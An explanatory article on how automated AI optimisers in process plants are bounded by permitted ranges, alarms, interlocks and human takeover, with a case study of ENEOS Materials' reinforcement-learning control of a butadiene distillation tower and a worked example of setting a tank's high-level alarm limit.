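# Alert limits, notifications and human intervention for automated AI systems in manufacturing

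## How an automated process is bounded, and where alarms and people come in

Automatic process control uses sensors, controllers and software to hold a manufacturing process at the temperatures, pressures, flows and speeds its engineers want. Refineries, chemical works, paper mills and food factories have worked this way for decades, with operators watching from a control room. Some plants have since added an optimiser, an AI system that adjusts the process to improve cost, quality or energy use. The Japanese company ENEOS Materials uses one to run a butadiene distillation tower. An optimiser can act without approval within its permitted range, which sets fixed limits for the settings it changes and for process variables such as temperature. A person is called only when something goes outside those limits or the automation can no longer control the process.

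Engineers at an automated plant must decide which conditions require a person to intervene, how early to alert that person, and what should happen if the person does not respond. These decisions depend largely on what other safeguards could prevent a disturbance from causing an accident.

### The layers of a controlled plant

Engineers build control and protection in layers, so that one layer can catch what another has missed. Take a stirred vessel in which a chemical reaction gives off heat and cooling water carries the heat away. (The temperatures that follow are invented, for illustration.)

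The basic control loops form the lowest level. A sensor measures the temperature in the vessel, a controller compares the reading with a target called the setpoint, and the controller opens or closes the cooling-water valve to reduce the difference. The cycle repeats, usually many times a minute. In its safety standard IEC 61511, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2003) calls these loops collectively the basic process control system. CCPS, the process-safety centre of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, defines it in nearly the same way and adds that it keeps the process "within normal production limits".

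A control loop can fail because a valve sticks or a sensor drifts. Guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) tells companies that run hazardous sites to assume that an ordinary control system will fail dangerously at least once per 100,000 hours, or about once in eleven years of continuous running. It also tells them to count such a failure as an event that starts an accident, and not to count the failed system as a defence against that accident.

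The optimiser sits above the loops. It reads many measurements at once and gives each loop a setpoint, for example 66 °C instead of 64 °C so that the batch finishes sooner. In some designs it bypasses the loops and moves the valves directly. In guidance written when parts of IEC 61508, the general standard on electronic safety systems, were still drafts, HSE asked companies to treat any learning system in direct control of a process as novel and to assess the risks. The technology has advanced a lot since then, but the classification still makes sense because an optimiser is part of the control system, and so a possible cause of trouble rather than a safeguard. HSE also wants companies to design ordinary control systems so that their failures do not trigger the protective layers more often than the layers' designers expected. An optimiser can trigger them more often even when it works as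 intended, because the cheapest operating point often lies close to a limit.

If the optimiser fails or an operator switches it off, the plant returns to the conventional control it had before, known as fallback control. The basic loops keep running with preset setpoints or the last good ones. Where the optimiser moves valves directly, a conventional controller must be able to take over each valve from its current position. The plant keeps running but loses the optimiser's savings. Fallback control helps only when the fault is in the optimiser. If the cooling-water pump has stopped, for example, the conventional loops can do no better than the AI system did.

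The permitted range limits what the optimiser can do. Suppose it may choose any temperature setpoint from 60 to 70 °C for the vessel. Software can fully enforce a bound on a setting, for example by reducing a request for 73 °C to 70 °C. A bound on a measured variable is weaker, because the vessel's actual temperature can rise above 70 °C while the setpoint stays within the range. The range can therefore limit the effects of some of the optimiser's mistakes, but not the effects of a pump failure or a bad batch of raw material.

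The permitted range is also different from a safety limit. The CCPS glossary uses "safe upper and lower limits" only for the design limits of the equipment, as distinct from operating limits that serve product quality. HSE similarly separates normal operating limits, which the control system maintains, from safe operating limits, which the protective systems enforce. It asks for an adequate margin between the two, and alarms are set within that margin.

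An alarm alerts the operator when the control system has not kept the process within its intended range. In the vessel, the alarm limit (the measured value at which the alarm is raised) might be 75 °C, and the operator might be expected to start a standby cooling pump. The alarm alone does not lower the temperature, so HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions in the Chemical, Oil & Gas, and Specialist Industries* counts the sensor, the alarm device, the operator, and the valve or pump that the operator works as parts of one protective function.

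HSE's guidance on control systems puts the chance that an operator fails to respond correctly to an alarm at about 1 in 10 in a well-designed system. With exceptional care over alarm design, instructions and training, and with regular review, 1 in 100 may be achievable. A company that claims better than 1 in 10 has to treat the alarm and the operator together as a safety system, which requires extra design and testing. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, written by a former HSE inspector, rules out relying on a human response to an alarm for major-hazard safety.

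The next layer is the interlock, which is automatic logic, independent of the optimiser, that stops equipment or forces it to a safe state without waiting for a person. At 100 °C it might close the valve that feeds fresh reactant into the vessel. ABB, which makes control equipment, describes the usual order in *Essentials of Safety Instrumented Systems*. A process alarm first alerts the operator to the rising temperature or pressure, and the automatic system acts if the operator cannot deal with it. HSE calls this kind of shutdown a trip, and uses "interlock" for logic that blocks a dangerous command before an operator or control system can carry it out.

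An interlock is valuable because it is independent of the optimiser and the alarm. If all three read the same thermometer and it sticks at 68 °C, the optimiser will not increase cooling, no alarm will sound and the interlock will not act, however hot the process gets. HSE asks for protective systems that are sufficiently independent of the control system, and suggests comparing the protective sensor's reading with the control sensor's to reveal any discrepancy. It also notes that actuators, the devices that open or close valves, are often the least reliable part of a trip, and recommends types that move to the safe position by themselves when they lose power or signal.

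Physical protection is the last layer before emergency response by the plant and its neighbours. Its simplest forms need neither electricity nor software. A relief valve opens when the pressure in the vessel gets too high, and a bund (a wall around the equipment) holds any liquid that escapes.

### Approval, supervision and alert-only operation

People can take part in an automated process by approving each action, by supervising, or by waiting for an alert. These arrangements differ most in what happens when the person does nothing.

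Under approval, the system proposes an action and waits for a person to accept it. Alarm specialists call such a request a prompt. *When is an alarm not an alarm*, by the industrial safety consultancy exida, defines a prompt as a request that needs a timely response but is part of normal operation, such as a request for an operator's authorisation. If nobody answers, the process stays at its old settings. This reduces efficiency somewhat and is often harmless, but not if the process needed the proposed correction.

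A supervised system acts by itself while a person watches and can take over at any moment. If the operator's attention wanders, the system keeps acting, in effect unsupervised, and the screen may show no sign of the change.

In alert-only operation, no person is involved until the automation sends an alert. The fully automated optimiser works this way. Its operator may be looking after other equipment or be out on the site, and may know little about what led up to the problem. The operator also cannot tell from a lack of alerts whether all is well or the sensor, network or alarm software has failed.

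A plant can use all of these with the same optimiser. Operators might supervise it during start-up, leave it on alert-only in steady running, and require a manager's approval before anyone widens its permitted range. Any defined condition at which a person must approve, correct, take over or stop is an intervention point. In alert-only operation, the operator no longer helps to control the process in ordinary running and comes in only at the alarm layer, where HSE's typical estimate is one failure in ten.

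### What counts as an alarm

ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682, the two main standards on alarm management, both define an alarm, in substance, as a sound or visible signal that alerts the operator to a malfunction, process deviation or other abnormal condition "requiring a timely response" (quoted in Dunn and Sands, 2020, *How to achieve an effective and efficient alarm management program*). Dunn and Sands co-chair the committee responsible for ISA-18.2.

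exida gives examples of what each part of the definition excludes. An event logged in a database for later analysis is not an alarm, because no operator sees it. Nor is a message for a maintenance technician, because it goes to someone other than the operator. A report that a step in an automatic sequence has finished is not an alarm because nothing is abnormal and no response is needed. A request to enter a laboratory result needs a response, but it is part of normal operation, so it is a prompt.

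Unlike an alarm, a notice informs without needing a timely response. The standards place an "alert" between the two. ISA-18.2 (2016), as quoted by exida, describes it as a notification of an abnormal condition that requires assessment or action but does not meet the criteria for an alarm. IEC 62682, as reproduced in the OPC Foundation's *E.2 Terms*, describes a condition that may need evaluation "when time allows". Here, "alert" has its broader everyday meaning of any message that an automated system sends to a person, including alarms, notices and prompts.

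Every alarm should require a response, because an alarm can reduce risk only through something the operator does. A message with no required action takes the operator's attention without reducing risk, and it sits in the same list as the messages that matter. exida blames much alarm overload on plants that use the alarm display to communicate everything the operator might need to know. The 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery showed that one person can handle only a limited number of alarms in ten minutes. Human Factors 101 advises designers not to make a signal an alarm if nobody can define a response to it. For events that engineers may want to study later, HSE suggests a log, with some system for reviewing it so that maintenance staff still act in time.

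The test works fairly well for an optimiser's messages. A move from 64 to 66 °C inside the permitted range belongs in the log. If the optimiser shuts down and fallback control holds the process without help, a notice is enough. If the operator has to change a feed rate within ten minutes of the shutdown, the message is an alarm. Predictions are harder to classify. A model might forecast that a pump will overheat next week, which is abnormal and worth knowing but not urgent. ISA, the International Society of Automation, notes in a technical report on advanced alarm methods that model-based predictions often lead to alerts in the narrower sense rather than alarms, partly because they are not immediately urgent. ISA's *Guidelines for Non-alarm Notifications* (2023) covers such messages, including those for people other than the operator.

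Plants apply the definition through alarm rationalisation, a review that justifies each alarm and records its cause, consequence, required action, available time, limit and priority. The review can also remove alarms that the plant needs, so a short alarm list is not evidence of a good one. Dunn and Sands report that one of them saw incidents at a former employer after a well-known contractor had "rationalized critical alarms out of existence".

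The current edition of the American standard ISA-18.2, *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries*, was published in 2016. The IEC adapted the American standard as IEC 62682, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries*, whose second edition was published in 2022. Many British plants also use EEMUA 191, *Alarm Systems*, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association whose fourth edition was published in November 2024.

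### Two ways for an alarm to fail

Two of the principles in HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* are that every alarm should have a defined response and that alarm levels should give the operator enough time to carry it out before the situation escalates. A plant that relies on alerts therefore needs correctly set limits and someone who acts when the process crosses them.

The vessel shows how either can fail on its own. Suppose its cooling pump stops and the temperature climbs by 1 °C a minute. The product spoils at 90 °C, and the operator needs ten minutes to start the standby pump and stop the rise. An alarm limit of 85 °C leaves the operator only five minutes, so the batch is lost even if they respond the moment the alarm sounds.

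A limit of 75 °C would leave fifteen minutes to respond. Suppose the alarm sounds on time, but the operator is dealing with a leak elsewhere and nobody else is assigned to answer it. The batch is lost again, even though the limit was good. In both cases, the interlock closes the feed if the temperature reaches 100 °C, so the vessel and the people around it are probably safe.

The two failures need different remedies. To correct a limit that triggers the alarm too late, an engineer can calculate how fast the temperature rises and how long the response takes. If the operator didn't answer the alarm, the plant needs a second person, an automatic action after a delay, or a change in the operator's other duties. A production report would record the same spoiled batch in both cases, so investigators need the times in the alarm log and the operator's record of actions to tell which failure occurred.

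## An AI system running a distillation tower at ENEOS Materials

ENEOS Materials makes synthetic rubber. Its plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, purifies butadiene, a raw material for the rubber, in a distillation tower. In January 2022, an optimiser supplied by Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control equipment, began to set two of the tower's valves without waiting for approval. The plant belonged to the chemical company JSR until April 2022, so the early documents carry JSR's name.

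The companies have described how they handed over control in stages and how the tower has run since, and nearly all the figures come from them. The most recent account, Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, covers a talk that Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials gave at Yokogawa's 2026 user conference. Yokogawa sponsored the article.

### Two valves and three aims

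A distillation tower separates a mixture by boiling it. The substances with lower boiling points rise as vapour, and the rest collects as liquid at the bottom. At Yokkaichi, butadiene and the substances mixed with it boil at nearly the same temperatures, which makes them hard to separate.

The tower gets its heat from steam and from the waste heat of other processes. Waste heat saves fuel, but its supply varies, as Kenji Hasegawa, a Yokogawa vice president, explains in Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*.

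Operators had to keep the level of liquid in the tower steady, use as much waste heat as possible and keep the product within specification. These aims conflict because more waste heat brings more variation into the tower, and an unsteady level can harm the product. Operators could use extra steam to hold the level steady, but that used more fuel. Rain and snow made the job harder because they could suddenly change the air temperature.

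The plant already had basic control loops and advanced process control, which uses a mathematical model to predict how the process will respond and gives the loops their setpoints. Neither could manage the two valves well enough, so operators adjusted them by hand about every 15 minutes, day and night. Sakura said the company chose the tower for this reason, since it did not want to replace automation that already worked.

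Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) subsidised the project. In METI's *スマート保安事例集*, a casebook on digital technology for industrial safety, Yokogawa and JSR said they were concerned that manual operation depended too much on particular individuals and that people made mistakes.

### How the optimiser learned

The optimiser uses Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), a reinforcement learning algorithm that Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed in 2018. The program tries an action, receives a score called a reward, and gradually learns to choose actions that earn higher scores, so nobody has to show it the correct valve positions.

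FKDPP was trained on a simulator of the tower. It read the simulated process data and chose settings for the valves. The simulator calculated how the tower would respond, a reward function scored the result, and the cycle repeated. Hasegawa says the algorithm needed about 30 learning trials to produce a working control model.

The reward function has to put all three aims on one scale. Suppose, hypothetically, that it adds one point for each tonne of steam saved and subtracts one for each percentage point the level is off target. The program will then let the level drift by two percentage points to save three tonnes of steam, but it won't if the engineers raise the penalty to five points. Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the Nara Institute, called the design of the reward function the key to reinforcement learning when Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant had formally adopted the system.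 The companies' accounts list the aims but don't report how the reward function weights them.

A reward function discourages bad results without ruling them out. The optimiser can still let the level drift too far if the steam saving is large enough, or if it mispredicts how the tower will respond, so the plant also needs fixed limits outside the learned model.

Yokogawa had tried the algorithm on simpler problems before it approached the plant. In 2019 it used FKDPP to control the water level in a training rig of three connected tanks, with devices that disturbed the flow at random. In April 2020 it tried the algorithm on a simulator of an entire chemical plant.

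### From simulator to direct control

When the Yokkaichi project began in August 2020, there was no established method for showing that an AI system was reliable enough for a plant. Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency acknowledges this in the English version of its guidelines on the subject, but still asks companies to verify reliability before they move from demonstration to real use. Two of the people who set up the project, one from each company, had served together on the committee that wrote the guidelines.

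The optimiser could make harmful moves in the simulator without causing real damage. Engineers could also use the simulator to check whether any way of moving the valves would satisfy all three aims. But a simulator contains only the behaviour its builders put into it. If they left out sticking valves, for example, the optimiser will have had no practice with them when one sticks in the real plant.

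Engineers then checked the trained model against plant records. *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, 2021) specifies a year of operating data for this test, enough to cover every season. According to Yokogawa (2022), the team checked whether the model's control was stable and how it behaved in periods when the plant had had problems. They also ran the model on live data and asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. If engineers found the model's behaviour hard to explain or its energy benefit unclear, they went back to training.

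Old records can only partly test the optimiser, because they show how the tower responded to the operators' valve moves. If an operator left a valve 40% open at two o'clock and the optimiser would have opened it to 50%, engineers can learn little from the level recorded at a quarter past two about what the optimiser's move would have done. A year of records also contains few rare faults, and perhaps none of the worst ones.

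For about six months after the review, the optimiser recommended valve settings and operators typed the ones they accepted into the distributed control system, the computer system they use to run the plant. This was operation by approval, but because the valves needed frequent adjustment, an operator who rejected a recommendation usually had to choose another setting.

During those months engineers could see how the real tower responded to the optimiser's choices. Sakura said the long review reduced the risk and helped operators understand and trust the model. However, the trial tested the optimiser and the operators together. If an operator rejected a bad setting, it never reached the valve, and nobody learned what effect it would have had. The published accounts don't give the number of recommendations operators rejected, or their reasons. That information would help show whether operators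 were checking the recommendations or just copying them. The trial also lasted only six months, so it didn't cover a full year's weather.

Manual entry also left the direct connection between the optimiser and the valves untested. A person typing in a setting would probably notice an absurd value caused by a software fault. Before the companies removed this manual step, they checked the links to the plant's safety and alarm systems and planned how to respond if the AI system malfunctioned. They haven't published the details of those plans.

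Direct control began on 17 January 2022. The companies had decided to count the trial as a success if the optimiser ran the tower for at least 30 days. It ran for 35 days, until the plant shut down for scheduled maintenance. This was the first test of the whole arrangement without a person approving each move, but it covered only part of one winter, and operators were still supervising. Yokogawa summarised the trial by saying that "only monitoring was needed".

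### What holds the optimiser within bounds

An overview of Japan's guidelines from the Fire and Disaster Management Agency lists three forms of protection: a mechanism outside the AI that monitors and corrects its output, a separate safety system, and people who take part in the decisions. Sakura said that the AI at Yokkaichi was "never the only safety barrier". Rule-based limits constrain the optimiser, the existing alarms and interlocks remain active, and operators can switch the optimiser off.

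The rule-based limits form at least part of the permitted range. The Liaison Council's summary, written when operators were still expected to make every decision, required the optimiser's output to stay within the equipment's allowable safety specifications. This requirement matters more under direct control, because no operator looks at a setting before it reaches the valve.

The companies give only one figure for the tower's level. In an interview in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff said that the optimiser works within plus or minus 5% of the target level, and that they would like to reduce this to about 2%. This is the optimiser's normal operating range, not an alarm limit, and the staff did not say whether the 5% is a share of the target or of the gauge's full scale. The companies' accounts also do not give the limits on the valve settings or explain what happens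 when the optimiser outputs a setting beyond them.

The same government summary describes another project by ENEOS Corporation and the software company Preferred Networks, which were developing an AI system to run refinery and petrochemical equipment. That system had to signal when the plant entered conditions it had not been trained on. Such a signal could call an operator while the level still looked normal, before a level alarm would. The summary lists no similar requirement for the butadiene tower, although the companies may have added one later.

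Staff at the Yokkaichi plant say they can stop the AI and return to normal operation through the distributed control system. But before the AI was introduced, an operator had to adjust these two valves every 15 minutes because the plant's conventional automation could not do it. The accounts mention no new automatic controller for the valves. Unless the plant has added one, stopping the AI means an operator has to adjust them again, which requires someone who is available and still knows how to run the tower.

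A cooling system at Google's data centres had a different fallback. DeepMind, Google's AI company, started with a system that recommended settings, and data-centre managers decided whether to use them. This saved around 40% of the cooling energy, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). Operators then asked for a version that would act on its own, because carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision.

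*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how the automatic version worked. Every five minutes, it collected readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. It estimated its confidence in each action and discarded those with low confidence. It then checked the best remaining actions against safety limits set by the operators and sent them to the data centre. The local control system checked them again, against its own limits, before carrying them out.

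If the AI broke a safety limit anyway, the system switched automatically and smoothly to a neutral state. Operators could also leave AI control at any time, and ordinary automatic rules would take over the cooling. Unlike the butadiene tower, the data centre did not need someone to adjust equipment by hand as soon as the AI stopped.

DeepMind also kept the automatic system within a narrower operating range than it might have used, and accepted smaller savings as a result. The improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months. Gamble and Gao planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

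The description of these safeguards comes from their developers, and cooling a data centre is a different job from distillation. Even so, DeepMind published more detail in 2018 about what its system did when something went wrong than Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials have published about theirs.

### What the results show

The optimiser controlled the tower for the full 35-day trial (840 hours) without a manual takeover, and all the product met its specification. It went back into service after the maintenance shutdown. Over the following year it kept the level stable while outside temperatures varied by about 40 °C between summer and winter and the feed's composition changed daily. ENEOS Materials formally adopted it in March 2023. By September 2026 it had been in use for more than four years, and Sakura reported no problems related to the model.

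The companies also report that the optimiser reduced steam use by about 40% compared with manual control. Yokogawa explains in a footnote that the comparison is with the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the figure doesn't apply to the plant as a whole. The accounts don't say how the companies allowed for differences in weather, feed or production between the periods they compared. A large saving is plausible, since operators had been using steam to steady a process that they could adjust only every 15 minutes, but nobody outside the project appears to have checked the figure.

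The reliability record is encouraging, but weaker than it may sound. If events requiring a takeover occurred at random, at a constant average rate of one every 12 days, the tower would still have about a 5% chance of running for 35 days without one. The first trial alone therefore could not rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate nearly that high. In general, a run with no events can rule out, at that confidence level, only rates higher than about three events per run of that length.

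Four years without a serious problem are much better evidence, and by the same calculation make it unlikely that the optimiser causes one more often than about once every 16 months. HSE's rate for an ordinary control system is lower, at one dangerous failure in about eleven years. A plant would need some 34 years without a failure to demonstrate even that rate from its own record.

The calculation also assumes that the optimiser stayed the same, but the four years clearly cover more than one version. Yokogawa's interview page describes a new, more stable version of the model that began work in April 2022, after the maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa's 2023 announcement says that the same model remained in use after changes to the plant during a shutdown, though the two statements may refer to different shutdowns. Plant staff were also working on another version, and said they could return to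 the current one if the new one failed. Every new version needs some testing of its own, because the old version's good record only partly applies to it.

"No problems related to the model" is also a narrow claim, because it does not cover sensor faults, network failures or operator mistakes, any of which could require someone to take over. The accounts do not include how many alarms the tower produced in the four years, how often operators switched the optimiser off, or how long they took to respond when something went wrong. They also contain no mention of drills in which operators practised taking over.

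### Whether operators could still take over

A long run without a takeover provides some information about the optimiser but very little about the operators. The record would look the same whether they had been ready to act throughout or had lost the ability in the first year. Operators may also get no practice with the two valves during months without a takeover. Experiments on automation have directly examined this loss of skill and attention.

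A member of the plant's staff told Yokogawa that operators phoned him several times during the first 35 days to ask if they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. The trial included no manual takeover, so the AI evidently stayed on after each call.

The calls suggest the operators were watching closely, but they also show that some did not feel free to use the off switch without asking. Perhaps they were unsure of their authority or couldn't tell whether an unfamiliar valve move was a fault or an improvement. In a fast-moving disturbance, a phone call could use up much of the time available, and the account doesn't cover what an operator should have done if nobody answered. A plant can remove this delay with a written rule that any operator may stop the optimiser first and explain later. A needless stop at Yokkaichi would have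 wasted some steam and added some manual work, provided the operators could still control the tower well.

The operators have since become comfortable with the optimiser. One interviewee put its reliability at 100%. Their confidence may be justified, but it makes them less likely to intervene quickly if the optimiser goes wrong. Staff also said it sometimes makes valve moves no human would think of, and operators who have learned to accept surprising moves will find it harder to recognise a bad one.

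The reasons for installing the optimiser make the problem worse. When the first trial ended, a JSR manager said that the people who kept plants safe were getting older and that the industry lacked replacements for them. Yokogawa listed one benefit as freeing highly experienced operators from controlling the tower by hand around the clock. This helps the plant and the operators, but if those people retire, an operator who has never run the tower by hand may have to take over when the optimiser fails. Kansai Electric, a Japanese power company, raised a similar worry in METI's casebook. It still relied on veterans' know-how to respond to accidents, and it feared that technical skill would decline as it automated routine work. To limit that decline, it was writing new manuals that covered the finer points of each job as well as the steps.

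Notes would help at Yokkaichi too, but they wouldn't prove that operators could take over in time. To test this, the plant could switch the optimiser off during steady running, with an experienced operator standing by. It could record how long each shift takes to gain control of both valves, how far the level moves in the meantime, and whether the product stays within specification. The plant may already do this, or its operators may get some practice during start-ups after maintenance. The old routine gives a rough idea of how long they would have. If operators used to adjust the valves every 15 minutes, the tower could probably run for about that long without attention in calm weather, and for less time in a sudden rainstorm.

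## Setting an alarm limit: a worked example

ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa have not published the alarm limits on their tower, but a hypothetical case shows how engineers can set one. Suppose a tank holds 100 cubic metres of liquid, so one cubic metre is 1% of its level. A pump fills the tank, and the liquid leaves through an outlet valve to the next stage. The optimiser may hold the level anywhere between 45% and 60%. An interlock with its own sensor stops the pump at 90%.

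The high-level alarm has to go somewhere between 60% and 90%. According to *Alarm Rationalization and Implementation*, a guide from the control equipment maker Rockwell Automation, the limit must be far enough from the harmful consequence to leave the operator time to respond, and far enough from normal operation that ordinary variation does not trigger it.

### Working back from the interlock

The engineers first work out the fastest rate at which the level could credibly rise. If the outlet valve jams shut while the pump delivers its maximum of 1.5 cubic metres a minute, the level rises by 1.5% a minute. They calculate this rate from the equipment's capacity because the plant's records may not include a jammed valve.

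They then estimate how long a response takes. The operator needs 7 minutes: perhaps one to notice the alarm, two to check the level against the flow meters, and four to reach the pump and stop it. The process needs another 3 minutes to respond, because liquid already in the feed line keeps running into the tank. In those 10 minutes the level can rise 15%, so the highest safe alarm limit is 90 − 1.5 × 10 = 75%.

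That figure leaves no margin for gauge error or alarm delay. The gauge may read 2% too low, so a true level of 75% could appear as 73%. The alarm also has an on-delay of one minute, during which the level can rise by another 1.5%. Subtracting both gives 71.5%, and the engineers set the alarm limit at 70%.

The delay between readings can use up the last 1.5%. The control system reads the gauge once a minute, so the level can pass 70% just after one reading and go undetected until the next. In the worst case, the first reading above the limit is 71.5% and the second, which sets off the alarm, is 73%, by which time the true level is 75%.

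The 7-minute response time is the least certain number in the calculation, and only timed drills can show whether it is realistic. Each extra minute the operator needs lowers the limit by 1.5 percentage points, so a 10-minute response would require moving the alarm from 70% to about 65%.

### False alarms at the edge of the range

Readings vary even when the level is steady, because the surface is rough and the gauge is noisy. Suppose the readings are normally distributed around the true level with a standard deviation of 3%, and their errors are independent.

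If the optimiser holds the tank at 60%, the 70% alarm limit is 10 percentage points higher, or 3.33 standard deviations. Each reading has a probability of about 0.00043 of exceeding the limit, which at 1,440 readings a day gives about 0.6 a day. The one-minute on-delay requires two successive readings above the limit, which would happen by chance about once in ten years.

Now suppose the plant widens the range to 65%, because a fuller tank gives the next stage a steadier supply. The limit is now 1.67 standard deviations away, and about 69 readings a day exceed it. Without the on-delay, these would produce about 66 separate alarms. According to *Alarm Limits, Deadbands and Chattering* (Naghoosi, 2011), the ISA standard treats 150 alarms a day from all sources as very likely to be acceptable for one operator. This one alarm would account for nearly half of that number. Even with the on-delay,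 which requires two successive readings above the limit, there are about three alarms a day, none of which needs a response.

If an optimiser gains from a fuller tank and is allowed to go up to 65%, it will stay there day and night, whereas a person would probably spend only part of the time at that level. If operators used to keep the tank near 55%, the plant's old alarm records would show almost no false alarms and would not reveal the problem. Engineers therefore have to test the alarm limit with the optimiser at the edge of its range, and set the range and the alarm limit together.

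In real plants, chattering alarms, which switch on and off in quick succession, are especially common when a variable runs near its alarm limit, according to *An Overview of Industrial Alarm Systems* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2015). At a power plant in Shandong, China, an alarm monitored the difference between the highest and lowest readings from 54 temperature sensors. Noise in the readings set it off 105 times in one hour, never for more than two seconds.

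The same plant had a water heater whose level was above its alarm limit for most of the day. Wang and Chen, in *Online reduction of chattering alarms due to random noise and oscillation*, counted 244 alarms from it in 24 hours and found that operators responded to none of them. This had gone on for more than six months. Wang and Chen used delays to reduce the number of alarms, but a level that is normally above its limit also suggests that the limit is wrong or that the heater is being run incorrectly.

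For the hypothetical tank, the engineers can also work backwards from the 70% alarm limit, which is fixed by the response time, to find the highest level at which the optimiser can hold the tank. If they accept one reading a day above the limit, that level is about 60.4%. If they rely on the on-delay and accept one false alarm a week, it is about 63%.

Moving the alarm to 75% would restore the 10-point gap for an optimiser running at 65%. But the true level could then be 80% when the alarm sounded. At the fastest rise, it would reach the interlock in 6 minutes and 40 seconds, which is less than the 10 minutes the operator and the process need in total.

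### False alarms, missed alarms and delay

An alarm can sound when nothing is wrong, stay silent during a fault, or sound late. *Performance Assessment and Design for Univariate Alarm Systems* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2012) measures these failures by the false-alarm rate, the missed-alarm rate and the average alarm delay. The two rates are based on time rather than the number of alarms. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal time in which the alarm is on, and the missed-alarm rate is the share of faulty time in which it is off.

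Let p be the chance that a reading in normal operation lies above the limit, and q the chance that a reading during a fault lies below it. If n successive readings above the limit raise the alarm and one reading below clears it, then for independent readings:

- false-alarm rate = pⁿ
- missed-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ
- average detection delay = [1 − (1 − q)ⁿ] / [q(1 − q)ⁿ] readings, counting the one that raises the alarm

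The first two formulas are special cases of those that Adnan (2013) derived for on-delays and off-delays in *Performance Assessment and Systematic Design of Industrial Alarm Systems*. The third comes from Wang and Chen. An off-delay keeps the alarm on until several successive readings have fallen below the limit. With an on-delay, the alarm is on only when the last n readings all lie above the limit, so a longer on-delay sharply reduces false alarms but makes the alarm slower and easier to interrupt.

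A deadband works differently. The alarm comes on at 70%, for example, but doesn't clear until a reading falls below 65%. Let c be the chance that a normal reading lies below this clearing level, and d the chance that a faulty one does. If one reading is enough to raise or clear the alarm, Adnan's model gives:

- false-alarm rate = p / (p + c)
- missed-alarm rate = d / (d + 1 − q)

The table applies these formulas to the tank with the optimiser at 65%. For simplicity, we assume the fault moves the level to 75% at once and keeps it there, so p and q are both 4.8%.

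| Alarm rule, with the limit at 70% | False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Missed-alarm rate | Average delay, in readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reading raises it, one clears it | 4.8% | 66 | 4.8% | 1.05 |
| Two raise it, one clears it | 0.23% | 3 | 9.3% | 2.15 |
| Three raise it, one clears it | 0.01% | 0.15 | 13.7% | 3.3 |
| Two raise it, two clear it | 0.47% | 3 | 0.47% | 2.15 |
| One raises it, 5-point deadband | 8.7% | 63 | 0.05% | 1.05 |

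The deadband hardly changes the number of false alarms here, because each isolated high reading still sets one off, and it keeps the alarm on for longer. The deadband helps much more when the level hovers at the limit. If the true level stays at 70%, the simplest rule produces about 15 alarms an hour. The two-reading on-delay halves that, and the 5-point deadband reduces it to between two and three. The engineers use both for the tank because the on-delay removes isolated spikes and the deadband limits repeated alarms when the level is near 70%.

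Sometimes no setting meets every requirement. In one of Adnan's simulated examples, the design had to keep false alarms to 4%, missed alarms to 3% and the average delay to six readings. A rule that required four successive readings to raise or clear the alarm met all three targets. Requiring three readings gave error rates of 6.4%, and requiring five increased the average delay to 7.7 readings. If the longest acceptable delay had been three readings, no rule of this kind would have worked, and the engineers would have had to relax a target or improve the measurement.

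Noise can also delay the alarm. When the true level is 71%, more than a third of readings still fall below 70%, and each one restarts the count. At the fastest rise, about one alarm in seven comes after the true level has passed 75%, even if the gauge has no constant error. Most of these alarms are less than a minute late.

Lowering the limit to 68% would reduce the late alarms to about one in fifty. With the optimiser at 60%, it would also cause a false alarm about every seven weeks. The plant could instead read the gauge more often and average the readings. In another of Adnan's simulations, averaging eight readings reduced false alarms from 39 to none and missed alarms from 263 to 31, but delayed detection by six seconds at one reading a second. The engineers keep the tank's limit at 70% because, if the interlock works, a late response would lead to a stopped pump rather than a spill.

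### When readings are not independent

All these calculations assume that readings are independent, but tank readings often are not. A small disturbance can hold the level a little high for several minutes, so one high reading makes another more likely. Tulsyan and Gopaluni (2019) point out that standard methods of alarm design assume uncorrelated data whose statistical properties do not change over time. They developed a method for setting deadbands that needs neither assumption.

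Suppose successive readings in the tank have a correlation of 0.9, and each depends on earlier readings only through the one just before it. The average number of readings above the limit doesn't change, so with the optimiser at 65% it is still 69 a day. But these readings now come in clusters, so if a single reading above the limit is enough to trigger an alarm, they cause about 25 alarms a day instead of 66.

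The on-delay becomes much less useful. Requiring two successive readings reduces the 25 alarms a day to about 13 rather than three. With the optimiser at 60%, the same rule gives a false alarm about every eight days instead of once in ten years. To remove most of these alarms, the on-delay would have to last longer than a typical disturbance, and every extra minute of delay would lower the alarm limit by 1.5%.

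Instead of relying on the assumption, engineers can run recorded readings through the proposed alarm logic and count the alarms. The readings should come from periods when the optimiser was holding the level at the top of its range.

### The alarm's record and its priority

The engineers now write the alarm's rationalisation record. Besides the cause, consequence and action, Rockwell Automation asks for other measurements that can confirm the alarm is real. Acknowledging the alarm does not count as an action. The record for the tank might look like this:

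| Field | High-level alarm |
|---|---|
| Likely causes | Outlet valve jammed or closed; feed too fast |
| Confirmation | Second level gauge; inflow greater than outflow |
| Consequence of no response | Interlock stops the pump at 90%; the next stage loses its supply, at a cost of about $80,000 |
| Required action | Stop the feed pump, then check the outlet valve |
| Time available | 7 minutes for the operator and 3 for the process, at the fastest rise |
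| Limit | 70%, with a one-minute on-delay; clears at 65% |
| Priority | High |
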